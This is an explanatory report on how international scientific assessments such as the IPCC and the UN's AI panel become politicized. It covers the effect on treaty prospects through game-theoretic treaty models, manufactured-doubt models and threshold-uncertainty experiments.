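# Politicization of international scientific assessments and its effect on treaty prospects

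## How international scientific assessments work and become politicized

An international scientific assessment is a structured expert review of existing research, written to inform governments rather than to report new findings. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. Scholars of such bodies usually define an assessment as more than the finished document. *Analysing the IPCC as actors, activities and forms of authority* draws on a 1997 definition by Parson and colleagues, which describes an assessment as "the entire social process" by which experts organise and evaluate knowledge about an issue and present it to decision-makers. This wider definition is useful here because governments can intervene at any point in that process, often years before a report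 comes out.

### From findings to rules

Governments often commission an assessment before they negotiate. If all goes well, they accept the experts' findings and then agree on a mandate, a decision that opens talks and sets their scope. The talks produce a framework agreement, which sets a common aim and creates a standing forum but imposes few firm duties. Binding rules come later, usually in a protocol attached to the framework.

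Climate policy roughly followed this path. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. They agreed in Berlin in 1995 to negotiate emission limits, and adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. It is less clear how much the science contributed. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018), a review of six environmental regimes, says only that the 1990 report may have helped bring about the convention.

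The ozone agreements came before the regime's own scientific assessments. Talks opened in 1981 and led to a framework, the Vienna Convention, in 1985 and the binding Montreal Protocol in 1987. Scientists first reported strong indications that man-made gases were thinning the ozone layer in 1988, and the regime's three assessment panels published their first reports a year later. Andresen and colleagues attribute the speed largely to other factors: the shock of the Antarctic ozone hole, American leadership, the small number of producers and ready substitutes for the harmful chemicals. They call ozone a "benign" problem and biodiversity a "malign" one, meaning one where interests clash. Scientists have long agreed that the loss of species is severe, but governments have mostly not followed their advice.

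The UN's scientific assessment process for AI does not so far lead to treaty negotiations. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments, both limited to non-military uses. The co-chairs of the 2027 dialogue are to seek "common understandings" on priorities, but the resolution contains no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

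### Who controls the text

Assessments come in two main designs. In a government-approved assessment, governments must approve the summary by consensus. The IPCC and the UN Environment Programme's Global Environment Outlook work this way. Andresen and colleagues note that IPBES, the IPCC's younger counterpart for biodiversity, copied the approach. In an expert-led assessment, independent experts control the text, and governments only nominate people or give advice.

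Governments can influence an IPCC report at several stages. Under the report procedures of the IPCC (2013), work starts with a scoping meeting that drafts an outline. The Panel, made up of member governments meeting in plenary, then decides whether to produce the report and sets its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected bureau of the relevant working group (physical science, impacts and adaptation, or emissions reduction) chooses from the nominees and may add others. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review a second draft for at least eight weeks, along with an early version of the summary for policymakers (SPM), the short version that governments must approve. Governments comment in writing on the SPM once more before their delegates meet to endorse the report.

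Endorsement comes in grades, which the IPCC explains in a factsheet revised in January 2024.

| Grade | Document | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summaries for policymakers | Discuss and agree each line, in consultation with the authors |
| Adoption | The longer part of the Synthesis Report, which draws the working groups' reports together | Agree it section by section, roughly a page at a time |
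| Acceptance | The full working-group reports | Agree that the report is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through the lines |

Approval is the most demanding procedure. Delegates agree on each line of the summary by consensus, with the authors present to keep it consistent with the underlying chapters. Once governments have accepted a full report, its lead authors may also change the chapters to match the approved summary, provided they list the changes in writing. The cover of the full report carries the words "but not approved in detail".

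The IPCC's governing principles commit members to "all best endeavours" to reach consensus on a report (IPCC, 2013). If they cannot agree, the Panel explains the differing views and records them if a member asks. A lone objector therefore has no formal veto over a report, though it can slow the session considerably. According to *Politics of approval*, the struggle over content is most visible at the approval meeting, but governments start trying to shape the report earlier, when the bureau is elected and the outline is drawn up.

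Experts lead the AI assessments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues had full discretion over the content of the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), while nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The UN's AI panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and the resolution that established it includes no step for governments to approve their reports. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a separate advisory council that could revise the wording and approve the final report, by a two-thirds majority if necessary, to "encourage political buy-in". The General Assembly did not adopt any such arrangement.

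The main argument for giving governments a say in the text is that it secures their buy-in. Rich countries tend to prize the autonomy of science, Andresen and colleagues write, while many developing countries see "autonomous" science as work done by the North for the North, and ask for political control at the final stage. The drawback is that the wording must be tolerable to every delegation. But that also makes an approved SPM useful to a forecaster, as evidence of what governments will put their names to. With an expert-led report, which is evidence of what its writers concluded, the forecaster has to find out separately what any government thinks of it.

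### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Some assessments change policy and many do not. *Global environmental assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, traces the difference to three qualities. An assessment has salience if it bears on a decision its readers face and reaches them in time. It has credibility if they believe the science is sound. It has legitimacy if they think the process was fair, meaning that it took account of their interests and let people like them take part. *Information as Influence*, an earlier working paper by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, treats all three as judgements that audiences make, so a report can be credible to one government and suspect to another. The paper also describes tensions among the three qualities, which an assessment body has to manage through its rules on who takes part and what the report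 covers.

A current dispute within the IPCC over the timetable for its seventh assessment illustrates the trade-off between salience and legitimacy. The Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, the five-yearly review of collective progress that IPCC reports are meant to inform, concludes at the COP33 climate summit in 2028. Reports that arrive in time will be far more salient than reports that arrive a year late, but the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, and the timetable is tight. In *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, an account for the Third World Network, an advocacy group focused on developing countries, Bomzan (2026) records the objections at the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. India said its concern was the "meaningful participation of developing countries' scientific communities". Saudi Arabia pointed to overlapping reviews and limited government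 capacity. A small ministry that receives several long drafts at once will comment on fewer of them, and its government will have less reason to regard the result as its own. The slower schedule that Saudi Arabia and India favour would allow more time for review, but two of the three reports would come out in April and July 2029, too late for the stocktake.

### What counts as politicization

Politicization means contesting, shaping or using an assessment to serve political ends instead of following the evidence. Both supporters and opponents of regulation can do it, and in Addis Ababa either camp could accuse the other of it. In Bomzan's account, the argument for the slower schedule is that it avoids "politicising" climate science to fit the stocktake, and Saudi Arabia objected to a work plan driven by "the political priorities of a select group". A government that wants the reports early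 could reply that delay also serves a political end, by keeping unwelcome findings out of the stocktake.

Rejecting a treaty is not in itself politicization. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol while accepting the underlying science, as Andresen and colleagues point out, and a government is entitled to do that. The whaling case is closer to politicization, and the pressure there came from those who wanted stricter rules. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling although its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. States may oppose whaling on moral grounds, but the commission's founding convention ties its decisions to scientific evidence, and the commission's majority has continued to reject the opinion of most of its own scientists. Advocacy that cites an assessment is harder to classify. When the UN's AI panel released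 its preliminary report in July 2026, the United Nations (2026) published with it an appeal from Secretary-General António Guterres for leaders to act "without delay". Such an appeal becomes politicization only when it claims more than the findings support.

Motives are hard to observe, so the label "politicized" is easy to misuse. In the early years of the acid rain talks, the United Kingdom called the evidence inconclusive and saw no need to act. The evidence was weaker then, but the doubt was also convenient. A rough test is whether a government would raise the same objection if the findings had supported its position. India's complaint about participation might well pass, at least in part, even if some of the states backing the same timetable would fail.

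### Five routes

The most personal way to politicize an assessment is to attack the scientists. Readers who think the scientists are dishonest or in someone's pay can dismiss the findings without examining them. The familiar example is Climategate, the 2009 leak of climate researchers' emails. But some criticism of experts is fair. After journalists picked up errors in the IPCC's fourth assessment, the Panel sought an independent review from the InterAcademy Council. The IPCC (2026) lists the resulting reforms, including a protocol for handling errors and a conflict-of-interest policy. Questions about money can also be fair. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth pay for the UN's AI panel. Such disputes over funding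 can arise even when experts control the text.

Governments can edit the text mainly where their approval is required. A delegation can ask for a softer verb or the removal of a figure. Authors can resist a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but they have a weaker case against omitting a true sentence, since any summary leaves out most of the findings.

Governments can delay a scientific assessment without disputing any of its findings, by holding up its timeline or budget. The Addis Ababa session was the sixth in a row at which countries failed to agree on both the IPCC's budget and the timeline for its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). On 4 December 2026, with funding due to run out at the end of the month, countries agreed on a 2027 budget at a resumed online session and deferred the timeline to a meeting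 in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the discussions encouraging. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science working group, called the official announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", and said that work would continue "under very difficult conditions". In the Reuters report *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, Varadhan (2026) writes that the impasse has lasted nearly three years and warns that countries may have to decide the next phase of climate action without agreed science on critical issues, such as how far some warming might be reversible.

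Expert-led bodies face a similar risk. Governments have no say over the wording of the UN AI panel's reports, but the panel depends partly on voluntary contributions. The UN General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during a review at the session that opens in September 2027.

A government can also take the blunter step of leaving the process, whether by no longer sending delegates, ending its funding or withdrawing altogether. This may strengthen the text, because the remaining members can agree more easily once the main objector has gone. But the stronger text is then a less reliable guide to the chances of a treaty, especially if the treaty would achieve little without the state that left.

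The last route is for a government to sponsor a rival review. It picks its own experts, who reach different conclusions, and officials can then cite a second document. A second review can be legitimate, but it is politicized if the government settled on the conclusion before choosing the experts. *Scientific consensus-seeking* discusses philosophers who doubt that science should aim for consensus, including Rescher, who argued in 1993 that a plurality of views is unavoidable.

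### Convergence, signposts and the question they raise

Assessment convergence means growing agreement among international assessments, and among the governments that back them, on what the risks are. One kind of agreement can exist without the other. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's preliminary report describe much the same dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence about AI's risks but may act too late if they wait for conclusive proof. The documents agree, but no government had to approve either text. Their agreement also counts for less than agreement between two groups with no members in common, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel.

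A signpost is an observable event that should raise or lower a forecast. Forecasters choose signposts in advance because almost any event can look like a turning point afterwards. For climate, the IPCC's March meeting could be a signpost. A forecaster could write down today how much the odds of tougher commitments at COP33 would shift if the meeting produced a schedule that delivers all three reports before then. The shift depends on how much more probable such a schedule is if those commitments are coming than if they are not.

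People who follow treaty-making often treat governments' agreement on scientific findings as a sign that they are closer to agreeing on rules. Politicization can make that sign unreliable. Governments may block a text on which the experts agree, or approve one because it commits them to nothing.

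## Theory: disputed science in models of treaty-making

No world government can make a state keep a treaty, so economists ask which treaties states would keep out of self-interest. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, use a simplified version of his model in which membership depends on the cost of acting relative to the benefit of each country's action. Governments have to rely largely on science to estimate that benefit.

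### The self-enforcing treaty

Kolstad and Ulph model n identical countries. Each one either acts, for example by cutting its emissions, or carries on as before. Acting costs the country c and brings a benefit b to every country, including itself. They assume that b is smaller than c, so no country acts alone, and that n times b is larger than c, so all countries would be better off if all acted.

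Each country first chooses whether to join the treaty. The members then decide together whether to act, and they act if one country's action benefits the members as a group by at least as much as it costs. Non-members never act, but they also benefit when the members do.

Suppose there are ten countries, acting costs a country 1 (c), and each action brings every country a benefit of 0.3 (b). Three members would not act, because each action would cost 1 and bring the three a total of only 0.9. Four members would act, because each action would bring them a total of 1.2. Each of the four would then receive 4 × 0.3, a net gain of 0.2 after the cost of 1. If one left, the other three would stop acting and it would get nothing, so it stays. A fifth member would leave, because the other four would still act and it would get 1.2 as an outsider instead of 0.5 as a member. The treaty therefore settles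 at four members. In general, the stable membership is the smallest whole number at or above c/b.

Each action is worth 3 to the ten countries together and costs 1, so the treaty's total gain is 4 × (3 − 1) = 8. If all ten countries acted, the gain would be 20.

If a dispute over the science halves every government's estimate of b to 0.15, action is worthwhile only when seven countries take part, so seven join. They expect a total gain of 7 × (1.5 − 1) = 3.5. The treaty has almost twice as many members but, by the governments' own estimates, is worth less than half as much. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty will achieve much.

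But if the doubts are unfounded and b is still 0.3, the seven members will actually produce a gain of 14.

| Benefit governments believe in (b) | Members | Total gain they expect | Total gain if b is really 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 0.12 | 9 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.08 | None | 0 | 0 |

Mild but mistaken doubt does some unintended good here, because more countries must join to make the treaty worthwhile. Once the estimate falls below 0.1, even ten countries together no longer think action is worth its cost, and no treaty forms.

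The accidental good deserves little weight because it depends on the assumption that countries either act fully or not at all. In *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) let each country choose how much to do. In their model, a treaty among identical countries has three members whatever the benefit, and a lower estimate of the benefit leads every country to do less.

Kolstad and Ulph's results also depend on assuming that countries meet only once, cannot punish free riders through trade, and do not pay each other to join. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) describes work by Chander and Tulkens in which the treaty lapses if any country leaves. That threat can keep every country in, but Kolstad doubts that it is credible, since the remaining members would probably do the best they could without the leaver. *On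 International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) analyses a game in which countries emit and invest in green technology over time, which allows comparisons between short and long agreements. Kolstad and Ulph offer their model as a way to understand incentives, not to make predictions.

### When one pivotal state doubts the science

The assumption that matters most for politicization is that all governments hold the same belief. If nine of the ten countries put b at 0.3 and one puts it near zero, the doubter stays out, but any four of the other nine can still form the same treaty because the countries are otherwise interchangeable.

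The result is very different if the doubter is a pivotal state, one without which a treaty would achieve little. In the example, a state could be pivotal because polluting industry would move there if it stayed out, so that each other country's action would be worth only 0.1 to every country. The others would then need ten members to make action worthwhile, but there are only nine of them, so no treaty forms. If the pivotal state believed that b was 0.3, it would join with three others and the treaty would produce a gain of 8, so its doubts alone are enough to prevent that gain even though the other nine governments have not changed their minds.

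As one of four members, the pivotal state would receive 4b and pay 1, so it expects to lose by joining if it estimates b at less than 0.25, even if it does not reject the science outright.

Four convinced countries could pay the doubter to join as a fifth member, each contributing 0.25 to cover its cost. Each of the four would still gain 0.25. If one left, the arrangement would end, because the remaining three could not afford the payment. But such payments also make it profitable to profess doubt. A pivotal state that privately believes b is 0.3 gains 0.2 as an ordinary member of a four-country treaty. If it can persuade the others that it sees no benefit, they cover its cost and it gains 1.5.

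### Why a government may contest evidence it believes

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much someone can learn from an informed party with a stake in the outcome. A sender who knows the facts describes them to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. The sender can say anything without penalty. The receiver cannot check the message but knows which way the sender is biased.

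In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, Wolitzky (2024) works through a numerical example that fits treaty talks quite well. Suppose the severity of a risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only one government knows it. The other governments want a response that matches the severity, while the informed government wants one that is 0.1 weaker. If the others believed its exact figures, it would understate the severity. They know this, so they do not believe exact figures.

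A rough report can still be credible. In this example, the informed government can truthfully report whether the severity is above or below 0.7. The other governments respond with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.85 for a serious risk and 0.35 for a milder one. At a severity of exactly 0.7, the informed government would like a response of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to lie when the severity is higher or lower. If its preferred response were only 0.02 weaker than the others', it could credibly distinguish five grades of severity. If the gap were 0.25 or more, no report would be informative. Crawford and Sobel prove that, under certain conditions, messages carry more information when the two sides' preferences are closer.

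A government that calls the evidence "too uncertain" may know much more than it admits. If it would oppose a treaty whatever the facts were, forecasters can learn nothing about the evidence from its objections. They can learn more when a state with a known interest in inaction accepts that a risk is serious, especially if the admission makes action more likely.

Scientific assessments can limit this kind of manoeuvring because outsiders can check much of the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes between models in which claims are unverifiable and people can lie freely, and models in which evidence is verifiable and people can withhold it but not fake it. An approved SPM is closer to the second kind, since delegates can cut true findings more easily than add false ones. A reader who knows the underlying chapters can ask why a finding is missing.

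Having several informed parties can also encourage honest reporting. Wolitzky describes a case in which the receiver acts on the senders' reports if they agree and otherwise takes a step that all the senders dislike, which gives each sender a reason to tell the truth. Wolitzky calls the assumptions behind the simplest version "not necessarily" realistic, and they may fail in treaty talks. When governments disagree about a risk, the usual result is delay, which some of them want.

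### Manufactured doubt

Governments also respond to their citizens' beliefs, which industries can try to change. *Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models an industry whose pollution may be harmful. Scientists run experiments and update the probability of harm. The industry can pay for reports that the pollution is safe, and citizens wrongly give those reports the same weight as independent research. The government is "populist", meaning it sets the rules that would be best if citizens' beliefs were correct.

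When scientists think harm is unlikely, the industry does nothing, because regulation will be light anyway. As their concern grows, the industry spends more and more on a campaign to hold public belief at a fixed, low level. Beyond a critical point, the campaign costs more than it saves, and the industry stops it abruptly. In the paper's numerical example, the campaign runs while scientists put the probability of harm between 0.3 and 0.97, and the public's estimate stays at 0.3 throughout. When the campaign ends, public belief jumps to match the scientists'.

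The cost rises with scientists' confidence in the harm because of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If scientists put the probability of harm at 0.5, the industry's reports must cut the odds by a factor of a little over two to bring the public's estimate down to 0.3. The factor is 21 if scientists put the probability at 0.9, and about 75 at 0.97.

This makes loud public doubt hard to interpret, because it can peak when the scientific case is nearly complete, shortly before the campaign collapses. Bramoullé and Orset think this may help explain the long delays between scientific consensus and effective regulation, and sudden reversals by industry groups over tobacco. The pattern depends on citizens never learning to discount the industry's reports, a strong assumption once journalists have exposed who paid for them. The model also covers one government and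 one industry, whereas in treaty talks a campaign would need to work only in a pivotal state.

Politics can also distort research funding. A populist government in this model may fund more science, or less, depending on which gives the industry a better chance to reassure people. An independent funding agency limits the damage. In the numerical example, when scientists start out 90 per cent sure of harm, society achieves about 10 per cent of the best attainable welfare if the populist government controls the research budget and about 53 per cent if an independent agency does. The agency's best strategy is then to fund so much research that scientists' beliefs almost certainly end up outside the range where an industry campaign is worthwhile. The published version, *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018), adds that under a certain condition industry campaigns harder against a tax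 on emissions than against direct limits.

Attacks on the source of a warning can serve the same purpose. An article summarised by the Paris School of Economics models an industry that spreads unverifiable claims to make a campaigning group look extreme. The industry only has to make politicians less certain of the group's bias for them to give its warnings less weight, even if their average estimate of that bias stays the same. In the same model, the industry can set up a think tank whose leanings it deliberately keeps vague.

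### Whether clearer science helps

In several models, research makes it harder for governments to agree even when nobody lies and the research reveals the truth. The political scientist Oran Young borrowed the phrase "veil of uncertainty" for one explanation. Countries that do not yet know whether they will win or lose from an agreement have reason to accept terms that are fair to everyone. Once they find out, the likely losers resist.

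*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) models three countries that know the total benefit of a treaty but not which of them will gain most. If they negotiate before they find out, all three join. If they find out first, a treaty of all three is never stable, and either two countries join or none do. Better scientific information can therefore leave the world worse off.

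Kolstad and Ulph reach a similar conclusion for a different kind of uncertainty, where b is unknown but the same for every country. If b in the ten-country example is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.45, its average is still 0.3, so governments that decide without further information form the same four-member treaty as before. The table shows what happens if they learn the true value of b at different times.

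| When governments learn b | Expected members | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| After they have acted | 4 | 8 |
| Before they join | 5 | 7 |
| After joining, before acting | 3 | 5.25 |

If governments learn b before they join, seven countries join when b is low and only three when it is high. Average membership rises, but the treaty shrinks when action is worth most. The outcome is worse still if governments learn b after joining. The treaty then has three members, which act only if b is high. A fourth country would leave, because the other three would act without it in that case.

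Much as in the last row, governments often join a framework agreement and then wait for further assessments before deciding how much to do. Finus and Pintassilgo compare this case to the Kyoto Protocol, because the IPCC published more evidence between the protocol's signature in 1997 and its compliance period of 2008 to 2012.

Finus and Pintassilgo find that when countries can choose how much to do and are uncertain only about the overall benefit, earlier learning raises the expected gain, because governments can match their effort to the problem. Learning is clearly harmful only when the uncertainty is purely about who benefits. In that case, with four or more countries, only the two that gain most stay in the treaty. Members can remedy this by agreeing on payments to compensate those who gain least. With such payments and at least ten countries, full information gives the best result of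 all. Finus and Pintassilgo think uncertainty about climate change is unlikely to be purely about who benefits. The journal version of their paper appeared in 2013.

Later work has not settled the question. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* extended Na and Shin's game to any number of countries and found that the timing of learning made no significant difference. *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion* (Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph, 2014) found that learning can help if governments are only mildly averse to risk, but does harm once their risk aversion passes a certain threshold. Kolstad's *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* measured the difficulty of an agreement by the side payments it would require, and found that uncertainty makes agreement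 easier. By contrast, the economist Richard Cooper, whose work Kolstad discusses, studied a long series of public health treaties and concluded that countries cooperated only once they had largely resolved the uncertainty.

The effect of an assessment therefore depends on what it clarifies. Findings about the overall size of a danger can help governments choose a sensible response, while findings about which regions will suffer most give each government a better idea of what to bargain for. Laboratory experiments have tested a related question, how people act when the threshold for catastrophe is uncertain. In most of the models, though, everyone accepts new information as soon as it arrives. Finus and Pintassilgo acknowledge that shared beliefs require some agreement about the evidence, and politicization can prevent that agreement.

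### Can expert consensus change what states want?

The treaty models take each government's interests as given and predict how it will respond to new facts. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that experts can change how governments understand their interests. He called such a group of experts an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share causal beliefs, standards of evidence and some basic values, and who want policy to reflect them. Leaders turn to these experts for advice when they face an unfamiliar problem. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where they help define the state's interests. Haas drew on his earlier study of pollution control in the Mediterranean, in which governments became more supportive as marine scientists gained influence within them. Algeria was among those that moved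 from opposition to support.

If Haas is right, growing agreement among assessments should matter a great deal, as long as the experts who share it have access to the key governments. In the ten-country example, those experts would need to raise the pivotal state's estimate of b above 0.25.

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that nature is complicated enough for different disciplines to produce different and equally sound accounts of the same problem. A molecular biologist may see a genetically modified crop as a precise change to a plant, while an ecologist may see it as a new organism released into the environment. People on each side of a dispute over values can then find sound science that supports their position, and further research gives both sides more to cite. Sarewitz thought that societies should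 first argue openly about values and settle on goals, then use science to help reach them.

The two accounts fit different conditions. Haas describes experts who already share values as well as evidence, which is more likely when one or two disciplines dominate a subject. Sarewitz's argument is strongest where many disciplines have a claim to the subject and the stakes are high. The early dispute over the Kyoto Protocol looks more like the situation Sarewitz describes. Kolstad quotes a 2001 letter in which President George W. Bush opposed the protocol partly because of "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". The European Commission's delegation in Washington also acknowledged that uncertainties remained, but concluded that governments should act urgently.

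Haas's account would gain support if a pivotal state changed its negotiating position after experts converged, while its government and the cost of acting stayed the same. The change should also come earlier in states where those experts hold advisory posts. Evidence for Sarewitz's account would be that states kept their positions as the science improved and only changed what they argued about, for example from whether a danger exists to who should pay to prevent it. The support would be stronger if a political bargain produced agreement while the scientific questions were still open.

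The ozone agreements are a poor test because the evidence improved at the same time as substitutes made action cheaper. In the treaty model, b rose and c fell. A better test would be a case in which a pivotal state faced a firmer scientific consensus while the cost of acting stayed high.

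## Experiments on uncertain and politicized science

Economists and psychologists have tested parts of this theory in experiments. In threshold games, players decide how much to spend to avoid a shared loss, and the experimenters vary what the players know about the loss. In other experiments, people see a scientific finding, sometimes alongside an attack on it, and researchers measure how much their beliefs change. One team ran such an experiment with diplomats at a climate summit.

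### A known or unknown threshold

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student received €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that they could not spend. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and students kept whatever they did not spend. If the group bought too few chips in total, every member lost about €15.

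The students did not know that the game was about climate change. They first proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding, and then bought their chips in a single round. Ten groups played each of four versions.

| Chips needed | Loss per player if the group fell short | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
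| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. For the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after the students had bought their chips. Sixteen of these groups bought so few that the loss was certain. The other four lowered its probability only to between 80 and 93 per cent, and all four incurred the loss.

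Students also promised more and delivered less when the threshold was uncertain. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed an average target of 166 chips but bought fewer than half that many, and 82 per cent fell short of their pledges. With a known threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Ambitious targets and pledges are therefore weak evidence of what governments will do while the threshold for danger remains uncertain.

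### Why doubt about the threshold does more harm

Suppose everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips, and each player plans to buy 15 for a total of €6. A player who buys none saves €6 but pushes the group below the threshold and so loses €15, plus €0.75 because the group has 15 fewer chips. Free riding therefore loses money, and the players only have to coordinate.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss changes little, because any loss between €10 and €20 is more than enough to deter free riding. With these prices, a player could gain by dropping out only if the average loss were below €5.25.

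The calculation is very different when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the usual €0.05, but most of the chips needed cost €1. Because such a chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, they would do best as a group to buy all 200, which would leave each with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. But each player does better if the others pay for the expensive chips. If nobody buys those, the group can reach 100 chips at most, and up to that point even a cheap chip costs its buyer more than it returns.

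Barrett set out the theory behind these games in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. In this theory, the threat of crossing a threshold is enough to make players keep an agreement if they know where the threshold is and the damage would be large enough. Players who don't know where it is lose that incentive.

This suggests that opponents of a treaty could weaken it without denying the danger, by persuading governments that the threshold might lie almost anywhere. Disputing the severity would be harder, since they would have to convince governments that the damage would be smaller than the cost of avoiding it. The experiment did not test either tactic, because all the players had the same honest information. But it suggests that scientific agreement that a risk is severe may do little to help a treaty when assessments leave unclear how much action would be enough.

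### How precise the science has to be

Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the width of the range. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), 500 students played the game with a fixed loss of €15 and a threshold that always averaged 150.

An expensive chip costs its buyer a net €0.95, because the buyer gets back €0.05 of the price. If the possible thresholds span W chips, each chip lowers the expected loss by €15/W, so buying one is worthwhile only if W is at most 15.8. The model predicts that cooperation can hold when the range is 10 chips wide but will fail when it is 20 chips wide.

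| Possible thresholds | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The groups' chances of escaping the loss fell sharply where the model predicted. With thresholds between 145 and 155, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping it. No group had any chance when the range was 140 to 160. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those of the first paper exactly, so they may come from the same groups and should not count as a replication.

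A modest improvement in the science may therefore change nothing if the remaining uncertainty is still above the critical level. For climate change, it appears to be far above that level. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Barrett told Climate Central that the uncertainty would have to shrink almost to zero, and that this would never happen.

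However, governments meet repeatedly, and the science changes between meetings. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a game with both features, played by 240 staff and students at the University of Western Australia in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could put up to $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, each player lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

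Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 per cent for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Uncertainty did much less harm than in the single-round game, where it reduced the chance almost to zero. An earlier experiment with the same ten-round game produced similar figures of 100 and 42 per cent.

Some groups received better information halfway through. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 did not help. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised contributions significantly. The chance of avoiding the loss also rose, to 61 per cent, but with only ten groups per version this increase was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups reached the $132 that would have made them safe, although this needed just $22 from each player and players were giving more than $20 on average.

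The direction of these results is fairly safe to apply to treaty talks, since experimenters on two continents found the same one, but the percentages are not, because they changed a great deal with the rules of the game. The players were anonymous, had equal resources and answered to no voters, and none had the role of a pivotal state. They also knew at least as much as real governments usually do, including the odds of every possible threshold. Cooperation suffers even more when players do not know those odds.

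Governments can also change the incentives while the science is still uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. A country that would lose more from such restrictions than it would gain from free riding has a reason to join, as long as it expects others to join. Forecasters should therefore give less weight to scientific disputes when a proposed treaty has this kind of enforcement mechanism.

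### How negotiators respond to forecasts

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, interviewed people who, unlike the players in these games, had national positions to defend. They spoke to 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at COP21, the 2015 conference that produced the Paris Agreement. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

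The interviewers asked how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100 if countries carried out their current pledges. The median policymaker saw only an 8 per cent chance of keeping warming below 2°C, the goal the conference was about to adopt in a stronger form. The interviewers then described a scenario with roughly constant emissions, showed what 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the probabilities again.

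About 19 per cent of the policymakers adopted the forecasts almost exactly, another 61 per cent moved towards them, and 18 per cent did not change their answers. On the paper's measure of distance, the average gap between the policymakers' probabilities and the forecasts narrowed by only about a fifth.

The policymakers' answers are not clear evidence of bias. The second question told them to assume a particular emissions path, but some may have kept judging whether that path was likely. In the journal version, Bosetti and colleagues accept that someone who knew of disputes about the forecasts could reasonably put more weight on their own view. The answers were also rough, since only 18 per cent of respondents gave initial probabilities that added up to 100 per cent and the researchers had to rescale the rest.

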